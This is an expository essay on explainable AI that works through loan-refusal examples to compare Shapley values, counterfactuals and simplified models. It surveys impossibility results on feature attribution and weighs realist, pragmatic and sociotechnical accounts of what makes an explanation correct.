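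The Shapley value of low income averages what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12\,[f(1,0)-f(0,0)]+\tfrac12\,[f(1,1)-f(0,1)]=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac12$$

Whichever fact comes first changes the decision from acceptance to refusal, and the other then has no effect. By symmetry, high debt also gets 1/2. The counterfactual explanation differs again, because changing only one fact still leaves a refusal. The nearest accepted applicant is (0, 0), with both facts changed.

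| Question about the refusal | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the output fall if only this fact changes? | 0 | 0 |
| How much does this fact add, averaged over both orders? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Must this fact change for the lender to accept? | Yes | Yes |
| Is this fact enough for a refusal by itself? | Yes | Yes |

Every entry is true, and anyone can check it against the rule, but each could mislead an applicant who saw nothing else. The applicant might conclude from the two zeros that neither fact mattered, or from the two halves that paying off the debt would get them halfway to a loan, when it would achieve nothing by itself. "Your income was enough for a refusal" might lead them to look for a better-paid job and apply again with the same debt.

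As with the applicant who had low savings, the numbers also depend on the comparison. If half of all applicants have a low income and half have high debt, independently of each other, the lender refuses three-quarters of them. When the comparison is with that average instead of an applicant with neither problem, each fact gets 1/8.

### Two features that always match

The two facts in the lender's rule are interchangeable, so they have equal Shapley values. In a second example, even the same formula can give different answers about which feature mattered. Suppose a lender's file contains an applicant's income twice, once from the application form (*x*<sub>1</sub>) and once from a tax record (*x*<sub>2</sub>), and the two always match. The model uses only the figure from the form, so *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>. Income is scaled so that the average is 0 and this applicant's is 1.

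Calculating Shapley values requires deciding what the model would output if it had only the tax record. The interventional (or marginal) method fills in the missing form with incomes from the whole population, ignoring the tax record, which gives an average of 0. The conditional method uses the incomes of people with the same tax record, which gives 1.

| Known features | Output, interventional | Output, conditional |
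|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Form only | 1 | 1 |
| Tax record only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional version, the form adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and the tax record adds nothing, so the values are (1, 0). In the conditional version, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (1/2, 1/2). The model, the applicant and the Shapley formula are the same in both versions.

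Researchers have argued for both versions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended interventional values for almost every use, because conditional values do not separate association from causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional values for managing risk, because interventional ones require running the model on cases that never occur. In the example, such a case is an applicant whose form and tax record contradict each other. Running the model on that applicant is harmless when *f* = *x*<sub>1</sub>, but a trained model could give almost any output, because its training data did not constrain it there.

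*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice "a catch-22", because conditional values avoid the impossible applicants but require a second model of how the features are related. Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that has no effect on the output. Some researchers see this as an advantage because it reveals indirect influence. Suppose the second column records race and closely tracks a feature that the model does use. A conditional value for race would alert an auditor that the model may treat racial groups differently in practice. It would not show that the model uses the race column, and concluding that it does would be the mistake that Rudin attributed to ProPublica.

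Interventional values are better for finding out which features a model uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of body mass index and weight, which are closely correlated. Interventional values can show which of the two a model depends on, which helps in debugging, while conditional values spread the credit across both. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of values on credit risk and biological discovery. A different one did better in each, and they concluded that neither is better in general. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) likewise recommends interventional values for explaining a model and conditional ones for exploring relationships in the data.

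### Limits on what an explanation can reveal

Several theorems show that the difficulty in these small examples is general. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, each fit a simple model to the complicated one around the case in question. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood of inputs they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

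Han and colleagues also proved that no such method is best everywhere. Let *G* be the family of simple models that a method can use, such as weighted sums, and let ℓ measure the error of a simple model *g* at an input *x*. The worst error of the best simple model is

$$d(f,G)=\min_{g\in G}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(f,g,x)$$

For any explanation from *G* that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least *d(f, G)*. This is because the explanation is a member of *G*, so its largest error over all inputs is at least that of the best member, and one can choose a neighbourhood that contains the input where that error occurs. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because that input may be too far from the applicant to matter. But it rules out defending a method as the most accurate without naming the inputs on which it has to be accurate.

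Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether an attribution can tell people how a model would respond to a change, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Their main theorem concerns methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its numbers *φ*<sub>j</sub> add up to the difference between this output and the average output over a set of baseline cases:

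$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

A feature attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The problem arises even with one feature. Suppose two lenders score applicants on income alone. Both give an applicant 0.5 and both have an average score of 0.7, so completeness requires the attribution for income to be −0.2 at both. A little more income would raise the applicant's score at one lender but lower it at the other, perhaps because the applicant would lose eligibility for a subsidized loan. The attribution is correct in both cases, but the applicant cannot tell from it whether more income would help or hurt.

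Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to any number of features. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution to a feature, they could construct a model that has both. Now imagine a test that uses the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour. Its sensitivity is its worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of reporting none when it is absent. They proved that

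$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss scores 1/2 on both, which already reaches this limit. The theorem requires a baseline that includes cases outside the neighbourhood and a sufficiently flexible family of models, such as neural networks. It does not apply to linear models. For a small enough change, the plain gradient does show whether the output is sensitive to a feature, even though its theory is much simpler than SHAP's.

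A worst-case result might not matter much if the worst cases were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues examined a simple family of one-feature polynomials with a random coefficient. They proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard datasets and used explanations to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

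The proposed remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs. This supports the realist view, since it assumes that the model's behavior determines an answer to the applicant's question, even though the attribution correctly answered a different one.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked how much an explanation rules out. A lender might be using any of many possible models, and learning an applicant's result rules out those that would have given a different one. In the paper's sense, an explanation is informative if it further narrows down how the model might treat other cases. An explanation that only repeats the result is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

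They proved that SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a deep enough tree can isolate any finite number of cases. Someone could change its predictions for all those cases without changing the applicant's SHAP values. If the tree can ask at most *K* questions about each case, it has at most 2<sup>K</sup> different outputs. Fewer changes can then leave the SHAP values the same, so the values become informative. They found that gradients, similarly, are informative only if the model's slope cannot change too abruptly. A counterfactual is informative about a complex model only if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, and the search programs used in practice do not guarantee this.

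They also considered two features that always match, like the form and the tax record. On such data, interventional SHAP values can be uninformative about even quite simple models, because the values depend on how the model treats combinations that never occur. Changing the model's outputs for those combinations alters the explanation without altering the result for any real person.

In all these results, simple models are the exception. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to exploit this by training networks with a penalty for disagreement between plain gradients and integrated gradients. On a housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, it rose from 56% to 79%. On another dataset, the training reduced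 accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Schwarzschild and colleagues suspected that this training made the networks closer to linear. They were right not to claim that agreement in itself made a network more interpretable. They had produced a new model on which the methods agreed, but the old model still had as many explanations as before.

### Equally accurate models with opposite explanations

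A decision can also have several explanations because different models can fit the same data about equally well. A set of such models is called a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

The lender with two records of income could have trained a model that uses the form, one that uses the tax record, or one that averages them. As long as the records match, all three give every applicant the same score. The table shows the Shapley values for the form and the tax record, in that order.

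| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Form only | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Tax record only | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Average of both | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The table illustrates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that one model can have several explanations, as each of the first two rows shows. The second is that several equally accurate models can have opposite explanations under a single method, as the interventional column shows. The conditional column does not show the differences between the models, because its values follow the pattern in the data.

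*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) gives an example of equally good models with different explanations. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four independent features, trained five kinds of model that all had low error, and calculated average SHAP values for each. Recent credit inquiries ranked first in all five. Two of the models reversed the order of missed payments and credit utilization, which are almost equally important in the formula.

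Li concludes that it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is true, and proposes giving a set of explanations instead of one. But Li defines faithfulness as closeness to the real pattern in the data. If faithfulness means closeness to the model, all five explanations could be perfectly faithful, each to its own model.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable under certain conditions. They define three properties of a ranking of features by importance. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model. It is stable if it stays the same for every model in the set. It is complete if it never leaves two features tied. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one Bilodeau and colleagues use.

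Suppose the set contains a model A in which income ranks above debt and a model B in which debt ranks above income. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say income above debt. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to model B must put debt above income, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption that such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that ordinary training does produce them when two features are correlated and the training process treats them alike. Each feature is then equally likely to rank above the other in any one model.

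To see how common this is, they surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each dataset, changing only the random seed, with XGBoost, a program that builds a sequence of decision trees. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) differed from the majority on which feature was more important. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The rate was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

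The survey counted a dataset in the 68% if it had at least one unstable pair of features, even if both were near the bottom of the ranking. It did not measure how often the "most important feature" changes, although Caraker and colleagues describe the figure that way in their introduction. The survey also used each feature's average importance over many cases, whereas an applicant wants to know about one decision. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are on average at least as unstable, if variation between models and variation between cases are roughly independent.

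They looked at single decisions more directly in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would get a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. But they found no unstable pairs in real data on 32,581 loans from the lending company Lending Club. Some features were strongly correlated, but one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other. Correlation therefore makes explanations unstable mainly when the features are also about equally important, as they were by design in the simulation.

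### What a realist can reply

Realists can accept all of these calculations. In their view, explanations that look contradictory are usually correct answers to different questions. Removing one fact at a time shows what would happen if only that fact changed, and a counterfactual shows what would have to change for the lender to accept. Once someone states the question exactly, the model determines the answer. Realists therefore see no problem with one decision having several correct explanations, as long as each answers a different question.

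This reply holds for both worked examples, but the question has to be stated more carefully than it usually is. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, an interventional Shapley value shows how the prediction would change if someone set a feature to its baseline value. For the lender's rule, that change is zero for each fact, yet each fact's Shapley value is 1/2. The Shapley value is instead the amount a fact adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the facts could be added. The model determines that amount, but few applicants would ask for it. Someone still has to decide which question to answer, and US credit rules leave lenders some freedom in choosing the reasons they state.

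A decision can have several correct explanations, but that doesn't account for every disagreement between explanations. The error that Lee and colleagues found in the Captum library produced numbers that were wrong whichever question they were meant to answer, and two runs of a sampling program may differ only because the samples were too small.

Realists respond to the Rashomon set differently, arguing that the lender made its decisions with the one model it deployed, not with the others it might have trained. Caraker and colleagues accept this point, noting that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking and that their theorem concerns the set. Someone who wants to explain only the deployed model can avoid the contradiction by giving up stability. Researchers who look for circuits cannot always use this answer, because they can find more than one circuit for the same behaviour inside a single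 network.

Caraker and colleagues prefer to keep stability. Their method, DASH, averages SHAP importance over many models, usually 25, and reports ties between features that the models cannot consistently separate. On the German loan data, the order of two features (job type and whether the applicant had a telephone) varied in 40% of comparisons until averaging removed the variation. This is a sensible way to describe what models trained on those data tend to rely on, but it can be false as an explanation of one refusal. If the deployed model uses only the form, an average over the three income models would attribute half of the decision to the tax record, which played no part in it.

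The difference matters to the applicant once the two records stop matching. If someone mistypes the income on the form, a model that reads the form may refuse the applicant, while one that reads the tax record would still accept. The applicant needs to know which model the lender used in order to know which record to correct. But if the lender retrains every month, the applicant may get a different reason each time even though nothing in the file has changed. Each reason could be correct for the model the lender used that month. To find out whether a reason would stay the same after retraining, someone would have to examine the other models as well.

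## The view that explanations are good only for a purpose

Pragmatists think that a model and its decision do not determine a correct explanation by themselves, because an explanation answers a question, and people ask about a decision for different reasons. An applicant who wants a loan next year and an engineer who wants to repair the model may need different explanations of the same refusal. Realists can say that the model determines the answer once someone has stated the question exactly. Pragmatists reply that the model does not determine which question to ask.

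### The parts of a why-question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this view its best-known form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On this account an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and every why-question has three parts:

$$Q=\langle P_k,\;X,\;R\rangle$$

*P*<sub>k</sub> is the topic, the fact the person asks about. *X* is the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives the person has in mind. *R* is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact would count as an answer. A direct answer has the form "*P*<sub>k</sub>, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Someone who gives this answer claims that the topic and *A* are true, that the alternatives are false, and that *A* is relevant in the way *R* requires.

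Questions often leave the contrast unstated. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple instead of handing it back to Eve, but not why he ate it instead of some other fruit.

A lender might score applicants at 0.7 times income plus 0.3 times savings, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and approve anyone who scores at least 0.6. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and savings of 0.1 scores 0.38. If the applicant asks "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", the lender can correctly cite either feature, because raising income to 0.82 or savings to 0.84 would have been enough on its own.

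Now suppose the applicant asks, "Why me rather than my neighbour?" The neighbour has the same income but savings of 0.9, and scores 0.62. The correct answer is savings, and income would be wrong because the incomes are equal. If the neighbour instead had the same savings and an income of 0.9, the correct answer would be income.

Sometimes the right response is to correct the question. If the lender refused the neighbour too, there is no contrast to explain, and van Fraassen would say that the question does not arise. If the neighbour's file was identical and the lender approved it, the contrast is real, but a fixed model cannot explain it. The applicant should then ask whether an employee overrode the model.

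The relevance relation matters as much as the contrast. Van Fraassen adapts an example from Aristotle in which a father asks why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed" is an impudent answer if the father wants to know whether the family expects visitors, but a good answer if he is rewiring the house and fears a short circuit. Someone who asks about a refusal may want to know which feature values led to it, how a wrong figure got into the file, or why the lender adopted that threshold. Running the model on altered inputs can answer only the question about feature values.

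Van Fraassen argues that people with different interests give different answers, rather than picking their favourite parts of one long answer. He uses an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. The planner means that the accident need not have happened even with those brakes. This holds the brakes fixed and varies the shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the reverse, and nobody can do both at once. The applicant also chooses what to hold fixed when picking a neighbour for comparison, because choosing one with the same income holds income fixed.

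### What makes one answer better than another

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how probable it is, by how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and by how it compares with other available answers. An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. In one of his examples there are 1,000 alternatives, and the topic starts as one of the ten most probable, at 0.099 each. After the answer, the topic's probability falls to 0.090, but every other alternative's is about 0.001.

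If these were an image classifier's probabilities for 1,000 species, a feature attribution for the chosen species would give this evidence a score of −0.009, even though the evidence separates that species from the others. The negative score is correct for someone asking what raised the species' probability, but it would mislead someone asking why the classifier chose that species over the others.

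One answer can also make another irrelevant. Van Fraassen takes an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright about a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admits both at about the same rate. Women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. "Janet is a woman" seems to explain why the university rejected Janet, until someone adds that Janet applied to the history department. Applying to history (*H*) then screens off being a woman (*W*) from the rejection (*B*), which means that

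$$P(B\mid H,W)=P(B\mid H)$$

A pragmatist can reject some explanations as firmly as a realist does. If the COMPAS system uses only age and criminal history, race makes no further difference to a defendant's score once those two facts are fixed, so "because of your race" is a bad answer to "what in my file produced this score?" But if an auditor asks why average scores differ between racial groups, the answer should include the correlation between race and criminal history.

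Van Fraassen was less confident about these standards than about his analysis of questions. Someone who asks why an event happened already knows that it happened, so no answer can make it more probable unless the person sets some knowledge aside. Van Fraassen admitted that he had little to say about which knowledge to set aside. Calculating Shapley values involves a similar difficulty, because someone has to decide what the model's output would be when some features are unknown.

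### From philosophy to XAI

Miller brought this tradition into XAI with *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research on how people explain things to each other. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, who drew on an earlier version of the review, Miller found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, often because the outcome surprised them or broke a norm. They rarely expect the complete cause and want only one or two causes relevant to that contrast. Other research adds that an informative answer should go beyond what they already believe. Miller also found that explaining is a social activity in which the two sides may argue.

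Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example from Miller to show what a single list of weights leaves out. Someone hears that a creature has six legs and four wings and concludes that it is a bee. Learning that it has three wings would not change this conclusion, because a bee can lose a wing, but two wings would suggest a fly. Only eight legs and no wings together would suggest a spider. Without a specified alternative, it is hard to say whether the belief depends on the legs, on the wings, or weakly on both. The wings are the reason for thinking the creature is a bee rather than a fly, and the legs and wings together are the reason for ruling out a spider.

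Feature attributions also involve contrasts, but the reader seldom chooses them. Comparing a photograph with a plain grey picture makes its grey pixels seem to have no effect, while comparing it with a blurred copy makes the classifier seem to ignore colour. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore liken simplified models such as LIME's to a do-it-yourself kit that an expert can use to answer many "what if" questions. A counterfactual explanation supplies one contrast directly, and a program can check it exactly against the model, but it may concern a change that does not interest the reader.

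An explanation can also be faithful but nearly useless. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when another $200 of income would have been enough for approval. They list five purposes explanations can serve. Two of these, winning acceptance for a system and exposing its mistakes, could conflict.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) conclude that people should stop looking for *the* correct explanation of a decision. Their example is a car that is red because it reflects light with a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres, because somebody painted it, and because the dealer had no other colour in stock. The first explanation suits a physics lesson, and the third suits a conversation about an owner who usually prefers other colours.

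Besold and Uckelman think that a reason explains something to a person only if it is relevant to their question, helps them act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. For example, an applicant may be refused because the algorithm's output was "no", but that reason gives them nothing to act on. Since people differ in what they know and want, any single answer may fail to explain a decision to some of them.

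Their demand that explanations be roughly true is the weak point. They use it to fault the story that Zeus causes thunder by throwing thunderbolts, which could satisfy a listener and even suggest an action, such as a sacrifice. But they don't say how much truth an explanation needs. They also require users to feel that their search for an explanation has succeeded, although a plausible falsehood can produce that feeling as well as the truth can.

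To justify accepting explanations that are not entirely true, they cite a doctor who spares a patient complicated or worrying details. That example supports leaving things out, as every counterfactual explanation does, but not saying something false.

### Whether anything could explain anything

If purposes help decide what counts as an explanation, a sufficiently odd purpose might seem to make anything count. Kitcher and Salmon made this objection to van Fraassen in 1987, and Salmon (1989) restates it in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*. The problem is that van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on the relevance relation *R*. In logic, a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, so one can take any true statement *A* and define a relation that holds between *A* and the question and nothing else:

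$$R=\{\langle A,\langle P_k,X\rangle\rangle\}$$

If *A* is the statement that Paris is in France, then "The lender refused you because Paris is in France" meets every condition for a direct answer.

The standards for judging answers do not help, as Kitcher and Salmon showed by asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. Suppose *R* is astral influence and the answer is the true position of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth. An astrologer with an ingenious enough theory can derive from this that Kennedy was bound to die on that date. The answer fully meets the standards because it is true, it favours that date over every other, and no other fact could be a better answer under the astrologer's theory.

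Kitcher and Salmon concluded that van Fraassen must either limit *R* or accept that any fact can explain any other. If he limits *R*, they argued, he has to admit that good theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what people can observe. He could not easily accept that, because the main claim of *The Scientific Image* is that accepting a theory requires believing only that it fits the observable facts.

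Lloyd and Anderson (1993) reply in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that *The Scientific Image* already allows a factor to be relevant only if accepted science treats it as relevant. The person's interests then select among those factors. Accepted science doesn't treat astrological factors as relevant, so van Fraassen would reject the question about Kennedy without evaluating any answers to it. Salmon knew these passages but pointed out that the formal definition omits this limit. He is right, but Lloyd and Anderson describe van Fraassen's view correctly, and a pragmatist can add the limit to the definition.

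Salmon also worries that writing it in brings back all the old problems about what makes a fact relevant. For example, logical deduction is not enough. If Horace belongs to a school board whose members are all bald, it follows that he is bald, but his membership does not explain his baldness. Lloyd and Anderson answer that realists and pragmatists alike can identify the objectively relevant facts only by using the best available theories. Kitcher and Salmon themselves dismiss astrology by appealing to twentieth-century science.

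The objection is much weaker against explanations of a model's decisions, because anyone with access to the model can test whether a fact is relevant by changing the input. A fact that never affects the output, alone or in combination with other changes, played no part in the computation. If a lender's model scores only income and savings, this test would rule out both the location of Paris and the applicant's star sign. Purposes still matter, because someone who asks why the lender set its threshold at 0.6 needs facts from outside the model.

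The model also calculates in one direction, from income and savings to a score, although logic allows inference the other way. Anyone can work out from a score of 0.38 and savings of 0.1 that the applicant's income is 0.5, but the score does not explain the income. Van Fraassen argued that a change of context can sometimes reverse the direction of explanation. In a story in *The Scientific Image*, a man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, so the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower. Salmon was tempted to answer that the man's earlier desire for a shadow of that length explains the height. Similarly, if the applicant had taken a second job to reach a score of 0.6, the threshold would help explain the income, or, on Salmon's account, the wish to reach it would. That is a fact about the applicant's life, and the lender would still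 calculate the score from income and savings.

### When a simplification misleads

Rudin objected that separate explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere. Some pragmatists accept this but deny that it is always a fault. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that XAI should aim at understanding. Strictly speaking, an explanation has to be true. Páez thinks this is too much to ask for many machine-learning models, but that an approximation can give people understanding without being true in every respect.

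Fleisher defends a similar position in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) by comparing post hoc explanations to idealized models in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. This is false of every real gas, yet the law helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. If such falsehoods are acceptable in physics, a post hoc explanation cannot be rejected merely because it misdescribes a model.

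That seems right, but it leaves open which falsehoods are acceptable. The lender that refuses anyone with a low income or high debt gives a small example. Its rule is not a weighted sum, but one can fit a weighted sum to it in the way LIME does. With equal weight on all four possible applicants, the best fit by least squares is

$$g=0.25+0.5\,x_{\text{income}}+0.5\,x_{\text{debt}}$$

where each *x* is 1 if the applicant has that problem and 0 otherwise.

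| Applicant | Lender's rule | Simplified model *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0.25 |
| Low income only | 1 | 0.75 |
| High debt only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both problems | 1 | 1.25 |

Reading any value of *g* above 0.5 as a refusal predicts all four decisions correctly, so the simplification is harmless for someone who only wants to know whom the lender will refuse. But the weights, like the two Shapley values of 1/2, would mislead an applicant with both problems who asks whether paying off the debt alone would help. Paying it off lowers *g* from 1.25 to 0.75, but the lender's own output stays at 1.

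A falsehood is therefore useful when correcting it would not change the answer to the person's question, and misleading when it would. ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS was misleading if COMPAS does not use race, because ProPublica wanted to know about race.

Following the philosopher Mary Hesse, Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish the properties that a scientific model shares with the thing it represents from those it doesn't share and those nobody has checked. A refused applicant can seldom tell which properties are which, so Fleisher's defence works better for the people who build and test a machine-learning model than for the people subject to its decisions.

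### What both sides accept once the question is fixed

Salmon, a realist, called van Fraassen's theory the best available account of the pragmatic side of explanation, and agreed that context affects which relevant facts are worth mentioning. Van Fraassen agreed that context cannot make an irrelevant fact relevant. They still disagreed about whether there could be a complete explanation that answers no particular question. Peter Railton had proposed an "ideal explanatory text", a full account of how an event came about, and held that a statement is explanatory to the degree that it reduces someone's uncertainty about the text. Van Fraassen thought that an omniscient being with no particular interests would have all the information needed for every explanation but would not have an explanation.

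Lloyd and Anderson argue that this disagreement makes no difference to which requests people should accept, which explanations they should give or how they should judge them. That seems correct for a trained model. A realist would say that someone who has read the lender's whole rule has the explanation of every refusal, while a pragmatist would say that this person has only the material for one. But once someone has specified the decision, the contrast and what to hold fixed, both will run the same test on the model and accept the same result. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend deciding what one wants to know before choosing a method.

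Neither side thinks a true answer to one question can replace a true answer to another. Martens and colleagues describe a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The lender deliberately does not tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model. The lender has correctly answered "what would have got me the loan?" but has not answered "did my sex make a difference?", to which the correct answer is yes.

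## The view that explanations are social and open to dispute

Pragmatists can fault the lender for not answering the woman's question about her sex, but they have less to say about why the lender got to choose what to tell her. Researchers who take a sociotechnical view start with this second issue. They treat a model and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. In their view, whether an explanation is acceptable depends partly on who asks for it, who gives it and who has the authority to decide whether it is good enough.

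Suppose the refused applicant with savings of 0.1 thinks that the figure on file is wrong. A call-centre worker can accurately explain that low savings led to the refusal, but cannot correct the file or rerun the model. A loan manager can do both, as well as give the same explanation. The applicant can ask both people the same question and get the same answer, but only the manager can offer a way to challenge the decision.

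*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) describes explaining as something two parties do together, each adjusting to the other. It distinguishes comprehension, knowing that something is so, from "enabledness", knowing how to do something. After talking to the call-centre worker, the applicant comprehends the refusal but still doesn't know how to get the figure corrected.

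### Whether explainability needs one definition

In *Social Construction of XAI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2022) apply a sociological theory called the social construction of technology to explainable AI. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed the theory in the 1980s, using the bicycle as an example. Athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it was dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call these relevant social groups, and they call the groups' different views of the same machine interpretive flexibility. The dispute ended when the low-wheeled bicycle with air-filled tyres satisfied nearly everyone, which they call closure.

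In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) divide the relevant social groups for explainability into developers, who want to repair a model; operators, such as doctors and bankers, who act on its outputs; validators, such as auditors; and the patients or customers whom its decisions affect. They recommend circuits for developers and counterfactuals for the other three groups.

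Ehsan and Riedl argue that a single definition of explainability is neither feasible nor desirable at this stage. Different groups mean different things by the word, and settling on one meaning now could stifle innovation and lead to premature conclusions. Ehsan and Riedl think researchers can make use of these different meanings without first agreeing on a definition.

*Systematic Literature Review* (2025) lists 15 definitions of XAI from research on education alone. In some, the aim is for human experts to understand a model's results, while in another it is to increase trust and promote accountability and ethics. The count somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, since two of the definitions are nearly identical. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) tried to give one definition for everyone, but that definition begins "Given an audience" and leaves the relevant social group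 unspecified.

Other researchers want the field to settle its definitions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) argues that unclear terms can hold back progress and that it would be better to define them "once and for all". Moshkovitz and colleagues call the lack of definitions the main open challenge in XAI. They point out that even feature attribution has no agreed formal definition, so researchers are unsure how to compare methods that contradict one another.

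The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a field can define its measurements without defining its purpose. A Shapley value has an exact definition once someone has chosen how to represent absent features, and it can be calculated without settling what "explainability" means. Moshkovitz and colleagues are right that whoever proposes a method should specify what its numbers measure, but Ehsan and Riedl are also right that this does not determine whether an auditor or a patient needs those numbers.

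### Showing what colleagues did

Dhar and colleagues build on work by Ehsan's group on the "sociotechnical gap", the distance between what a system technically offers and what the people around it need. Their framework for closing the gap consists of three questions, answered in order: who needs the explanation, what they need explained, and how to deliver it. For example, if a model detects early signs of a disease, a doctor may need to know how often it raises false alarms, while a patient may need a short summary in plain language.

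People sometimes need information that is outside the model. For *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) held workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies and asked what they would want to know about other users of an AI system. The participants settled on who did what with the system, when, and why, which the researchers call social transparency.

They then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems, in fields including sales, cybersecurity and health care. Each participant played a salesperson deciding what to charge a client for software. An AI tool recommended $100 and listed the factors behind that figure, such as the cost price and sales quota. The participant named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10.

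The interviewer next showed how often teammates had sold at the recommended price, and then records of three earlier decisions. Each record gave the colleague's name and job, whether they had followed the tool's recommendation, whether the sale had gone through, the date, and a comment explaining their reasons. One record was from a director who had sold below cost to keep a customer.

After seeing the records, 26 of the 29 participants lowered their price. The average fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and the prices varied less, with the standard deviation falling from $57.20 to $15.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Of the four kinds of information, participants ranked what had happened and why well above who was involved and when.

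These figures don't show that the participants made better decisions. The researchers had invented the records, there was no correct price, and no comparison group saw records that pointed towards a higher price. Ehsan and colleagues did not design the study to measure the size of an effect and present the numbers only as a guide to the interviews. Participants may have copied the director. Several said that the director's discount gave them permission to offer one, and a cybersecurity analyst liked knowing that a colleague had made a similar choice because "It distributes the risk." People can feel this kind of confidence about a bad decision too, because it comes from feeling protected against blame.

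The interviews do show that people can want information that a faithful explanation of the model cannot give them. Even if the tool's list of factors had been a perfect account of how it arrived at $100, the salesperson would not have known that the client's budget had been cut, or that a pandemic had changed the market since the tool's data were collected. One participant came away more confident in their own judgement and less confident in the AI. The colleagues' comments were about whether to charge the recommended price, which is a different question from why the tool recommended it.

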